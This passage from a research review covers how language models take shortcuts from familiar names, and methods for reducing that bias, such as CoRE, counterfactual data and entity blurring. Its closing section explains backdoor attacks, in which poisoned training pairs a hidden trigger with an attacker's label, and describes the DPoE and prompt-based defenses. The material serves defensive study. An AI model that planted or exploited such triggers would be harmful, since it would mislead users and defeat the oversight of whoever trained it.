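| OpenAI o1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The models rarely answered "Paris". GPT-4o always attempted the sum but usually got it wrong when the words formed a question. Since the key was in the prompt and the arithmetic was easy, this is the clearest evidence here that the meaning of words can disrupt a procedure the model can otherwise carry out. Part of the effect may come from phrases like "answer in one word", which a model could take as a real instruction. De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine capacity for reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with o1's 94%. The two reasoning models, r1 and o1, are at opposite ends of the table,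 so susceptibility varied widely even among models of that generation. All four models are now old.

Researchers have also looked for shortcuts inside models. In a 2025 study in the ACL's *Findings*, Yang and colleagues examined models' internal states as they answered two-step questions without writing out their reasoning. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of such work by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that the models formed an internal representation of the intermediate entity when they combined the facts, but not on questions open to shortcuts. EureQA was meant to draw a similar distinction. The survey also describes errors that occur because a model works out the first step too late in its layers for the second step to use it. These errors involve no misleading name, and repeating part of the computation can correct them.

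In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the supplied-facts experiment. They gave a small Llama-2 model 5,000 one-step questions about films, each with about 20 triplets that included the answer. The model still made mistakes. They measured how closely its internal state matched the supplied facts and how much of its attention went to the triplets on the shortest path between the question and the answer. They call heavy attention to this path a shortcut, but on a one-step question the path is the evidence the model needs.

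In their results, this kind of shortcut was only weakly correlated with whether an answer was right. The correlation was 0.05 in absolute value, compared with 0.15 for how well the answer matched the supplied facts. Among answers that matched the facts poorly, 22.2% were wrong when attention was spread out and 10.9% were wrong when it was concentrated on the shortest path.

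## Reducing reliance on shortcuts in Chen's other work

In the research statement he wrote for his tenure review in July 2025, Chen attributes the guessing he had seen in information-extraction models to "prediction shortcuts". He traces these to knowledge from pretraining, skewed training data and quirks in how people labeled it. He lists several remedies without citing EureQA, but Bangzheng Li and Fei Wang worked on both EureQA and some of the remedies, and EureQA cites one of those remedies. The work also addresses a similar problem, in which a familiar name can lead a model to an answer that the evidence doesn't support.

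### Subtracting the guess

In relation extraction, a model reads a sentence and chooses the relation between two entities named in it from a fixed list. In "Mary gave birth to Jerry", Mary is Jerry's parent, and changing the names would not change that relation. A model with entity bias answers partly from what it associates with the names. Yiwei Wang, Chen and colleagues proposed a correction for this bias, called CoRE, that needs no retraining in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022).

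CoRE runs the model on the full sentence, then on a version that masks everything except the two names, and then on a completely masked version. The names-only run estimates the entity bias. The blank run shows which relations the model favors regardless of the input, perhaps because they were common in training. CoRE then subtracts both:

Y(final) = Y(full) − λ₁ Y(names) − λ₂ Y(blank)

Each Y is a list of scores, one for each relation, and λ₁ and λ₂ control how much to subtract. Yiwei Wang and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ by trying values between −2 and 2 on separate validation data.

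One of their test sentences describes a woman named Bibi who refused her fellow farmhands' demands that she convert to Islam. The model answered that Islam was her religion, and it gave the same answer from the names "Bibi" and "Islam" alone. CoRE changed the answer to "no relation", which is correct. The scores below are invented to illustrate the calculation, with λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.2:

| Relation | Full sentence | Names only | Blank | Final score |
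|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 − 2 − 0 = 3.0 |
| No relation | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 3.3 |

"Religion" loses because most of its score came from the names. If the sentence had described Bibi as a Muslim, the wording would presumably have raised that score enough for "religion" to win even after the subtraction.

For three of the relations, the names alone produced the model's original answer more than half the time. Not all of this is error, because one of the three links a person to a job title, and anyone who sees a name next to "treasurer" can guess the relation.

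On TACRED, a standard set of test sentences, CoRE raised the LUKE model's score from 58.8 to 61.7. The score is F1, which penalizes both missed and invented relations, averaged so that rare relations count as much as common ones. The gain was much larger, from 51.9 to 69.3, on the sentences where the names-only answer was wrong. But that selection favors CoRE because it leaves out every sentence where the names point to the right relation, which is where subtracting their influence could do harm. With CoRE, LUKE scored higher on these supposedly difficult sentences than on the full test.

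### Changing the training examples

Another remedy is to change what the model learns. In *Does Your Model Classify Entities Reasonably?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied entity typing, in which a model chooses words that describe what a name or phrase refers to in a particular sentence. A model that relies on the name might label the Lincoln in "Lincoln won the 400 meters" a president (an invented example). Xu and colleagues identified six kinds of bias and used counterfactual data augmentation, adding training examples in which the usual shortcut no longer gives the right label. The models they tested then did better on both the original test set and a debiased one.

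*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses language models to write such examples for a task in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A small model trained on both sentences was right 89.4% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the second sentence alone, it reached 61.6%, although guessing would give about 33%. They argue that 61.6% is the proper baseline for the task. EureQA could use a similar baseline, the share of questions that a model answers correctly from the visible names alone. Li and colleagues describe such a test only for the DiCaprio question.

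### Blurring the name

Masking names removes useful information along with the bias. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Fei Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the information that similar names share. They give the example "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99." GPT-3.5 answered "founder" when asked whether Gates was a founder or a visitor in this context.

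Their starting point is a formula from the study of cause and effect:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, E) P(E), summed over all entities E

Here X is the text, Y is the answer and E is the entity. The formula averages the prediction over all the names that could have been in the sentence, weighted by how common they are, instead of relying on the one name that is there. Calculating this for a whole language model is impractical, so Fei Wang and colleagues approximate it at the input.

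When they can train the model, they take the vector for a name and find its three nearest neighbors. These four points mark out a small region. During training, the method replaces the name's vector with a random point in this region, and after training it uses the center. The center of a region around Gates, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos should still represent a person, and perhaps a technology executive, but have less to do with Microsoft. In practice the method is cruder, because the models they used have vectors for pieces of words, not for whole names.

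They tested the method on relation extraction and on answering questions about a passage. The second and fourth columns of scores give results on versions of the tests with replaced names or answers:

| Training method | Relations, original | Relations, replaced | Reading, original | Reading, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| CoRE | 71.3 | 61.2 | – | – |
| Names masked | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
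| Names randomly substituted | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Names blurred | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

Blurring gave the best results on the replaced versions, scoring 5.7 points higher than ordinary training on relations and 9.1 points higher on reading. It only slightly lowered the score on the original relation test. But most of the reading gain came from substitution. Fei Wang and colleagues blurred names in training data that already had substituted answers, and the blurring added only 1.4 points.

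CoRE did slightly worse than ordinary training on the replaced names, which makes its large gain on the selected sentences less convincing. Fei Wang and colleagues, including Yiwei Wang and Chen, say it did worse because they designed it for data in which the relations are equally common and, for this test, set its subtraction weights on data with a very different mix of names.

### Hiding names in the prompt

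For models that users can access only through prompts, Fei Wang and colleagues replace each name with a label and define the label with a list of similar names. In the Microsoft example, they ask the model to assume that "subject_entity" could be Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs, and that "object_entity" could be Google, Microsoft or Meta. The sentence and question then use only the labels. With this change, GPT-3.5 answered "visitor". The model generates the similar names itself, so the method needs no outside database.

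They tested this on passages in which earlier researchers had replaced the correct answer with another name of the same type. A model that relies on memory instead of the passage gives the original answer. With no additional instructions, the method scored 20.5 points higher on reading than the best of the earlier prompts. One of those prompts presents the passage as something "Bob said" and asks for Bob's opinion.

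The definitions were necessary. Without them, GPT-3.5 stopped relying on memory and never gave the remembered relation in the relation test, but it also lost information it needed to answer, and its F1 fell from 71.8 to 37.9. The order of the names also mattered. When Gates and Microsoft were in the same position in their lists, GPT-3.5 gave the remembered relation much more often, apparently because it could pair them up again.

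EureQA also replaces names with labels, but for a different purpose. In the prompts above, the passage contains the answer, and the model's memory interferes with using it. A EureQA question contains only clues, so the model has to recall the facts and combine them. This makes the remedies hard to apply to EureQA. For example, replacing *Gardener of Eden* with a blend of similar films would remove the fact that identifies its producers.

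A related problem is that subtracting a names-only prediction can penalize the right answer, as it would in the DiCaprio question, where the keywords alone suggest that answer. In relation extraction, the words around the names provide separate evidence that can outweigh the subtraction, but in EureQA the same title brings up both the association and the fact, so a names-only run cannot measure them separately. A free-form answer also has no short list of options to score.

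The remedies fit better when the prompt supplies the facts, as when GPT-4 received lists of candidates and scored 62.0%. One could replace every real name in the lists and the question with a consistent neutral code. GPT-4 could then still match the clues, but without associations with the names affecting its answers. A large rise in accuracy would suggest that the names had been misleading it, while a score near 62% would suggest that it had trouble keeping track of the steps. Li and colleagues did not run this test or try any of the remedies described here on EureQA. The later training by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did not target shortcuts.

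### From shortcuts to planted triggers

Attackers create some shortcuts deliberately. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds training examples that pair a hidden signal, or trigger, with a chosen label. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then gives that label. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats the trigger as an artificial shortcut, so a method for removing ordinary shortcuts can also defend against backdoor attacks.

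They use a method called product of experts, which trains two models together. One is shallow, consisting of only the first few layers of the network, and tends to learn the trigger because a fixed trigger is easier to learn than the real task. The other is the main model. During training, the method combines their predictions:

p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

Here p holds the main model's probabilities for the labels, b holds the shallow model's, and β controls the shallow model's influence. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the products to add up to 1.

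Suppose there are two labels. The main model gives each a probability of 50%, while the shallow model, which has learned the trigger, gives the attacker's label 95%. The combined prediction also gives the attacker's label 95%. This nearly matches the label in the poisoned data, so training does little to teach the main model the trigger. On an ordinary example, the shallow model's prediction is uncertain, so the main model has to learn the task. After training, the defender discards the shallow model.

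Backdoors differ from ordinary shortcuts in that the attacker has usually changed the labels of the poisoned examples, so the main model must also avoid learning from false labels. Liu and colleagues therefore added existing techniques for training on unreliable labels and named the combination DPoE, for "denoised product of experts". The table shows the percentage of cases in which a trigger led to the attacker's label in a test of classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. The DPoE figures are for one of the four techniques they tried.

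| Type of trigger | No defense | DPoE | Model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 97.8 | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| A sentence | 99.8 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| Sentence structure | 95.8 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| All three mixed | 96.8 | 12.7 | 20.6 |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because even a model that has never seen a trigger will misread some altered reviews. By that standard, DPoE removed essentially all of the backdoor's effect on these reviews. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed between 88.9% and 91.5%, compared with 91.2% for the model trained on clean data. On news articles with mixed triggers, attacks on the same version of DPoE still succeeded 10.1% of the time, well above the clean model's 2.1%.

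The defense works because a trigger is simple and always points to the same label. The associations in EureQA are less uniform, since each name suggests different people and films, and a shallow model would probably not separate them from real knowledge. Liu and colleagues also tested only classification tasks, and their method requires control over training. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense for models available only through prompts, which adds clean worked examples to the prompt. It outperformed earlier defenses in most of their tests.

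### Later work and Chen's plans

Two of the group's 2025 papers address hallucination and reasoning more directly. In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) build on methods that suppress superficial patterns by contrasting the predictions of a model's different layers. The approach resembles CoRE's comparison of two predictions, but needs no names-only run and works on free-form text. Their version learns when to apply the contrast and outperformed earlier methods on five benchmarks.

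In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) ran computer programs, recorded what happened at each step, and turned the records into written reasoning for training models. Because this reasoning comes from programs that actually ran, it is much less likely to contain steps that sound plausible but are made up. Li and colleagues proposed a similar approach in the EureQA paper, using records of how people solve problems to train or guide models.

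Accurate steps may not be enough if a model can still reach the answer without them. Wang and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c, some of which had a shortcut. For example, if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are. When a shortcut was available, the models' answers depended less on the written middle step.

Chen plans to develop methods that automatically detect complex shortcuts, including those that depend on sentence structure or on combinations of features. CoRE requires a researcher to decide in advance that names are the problem, and Xu and colleagues had to define their six biases before they could write examples to counter them. DPoE needs no description of the trigger, but it assumes that a shallow model will learn the shortcut first. A method that checked one name at a time could miss the shortcut in questions like the DiCaprio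 one, where it may depend on two film titles appearing together.
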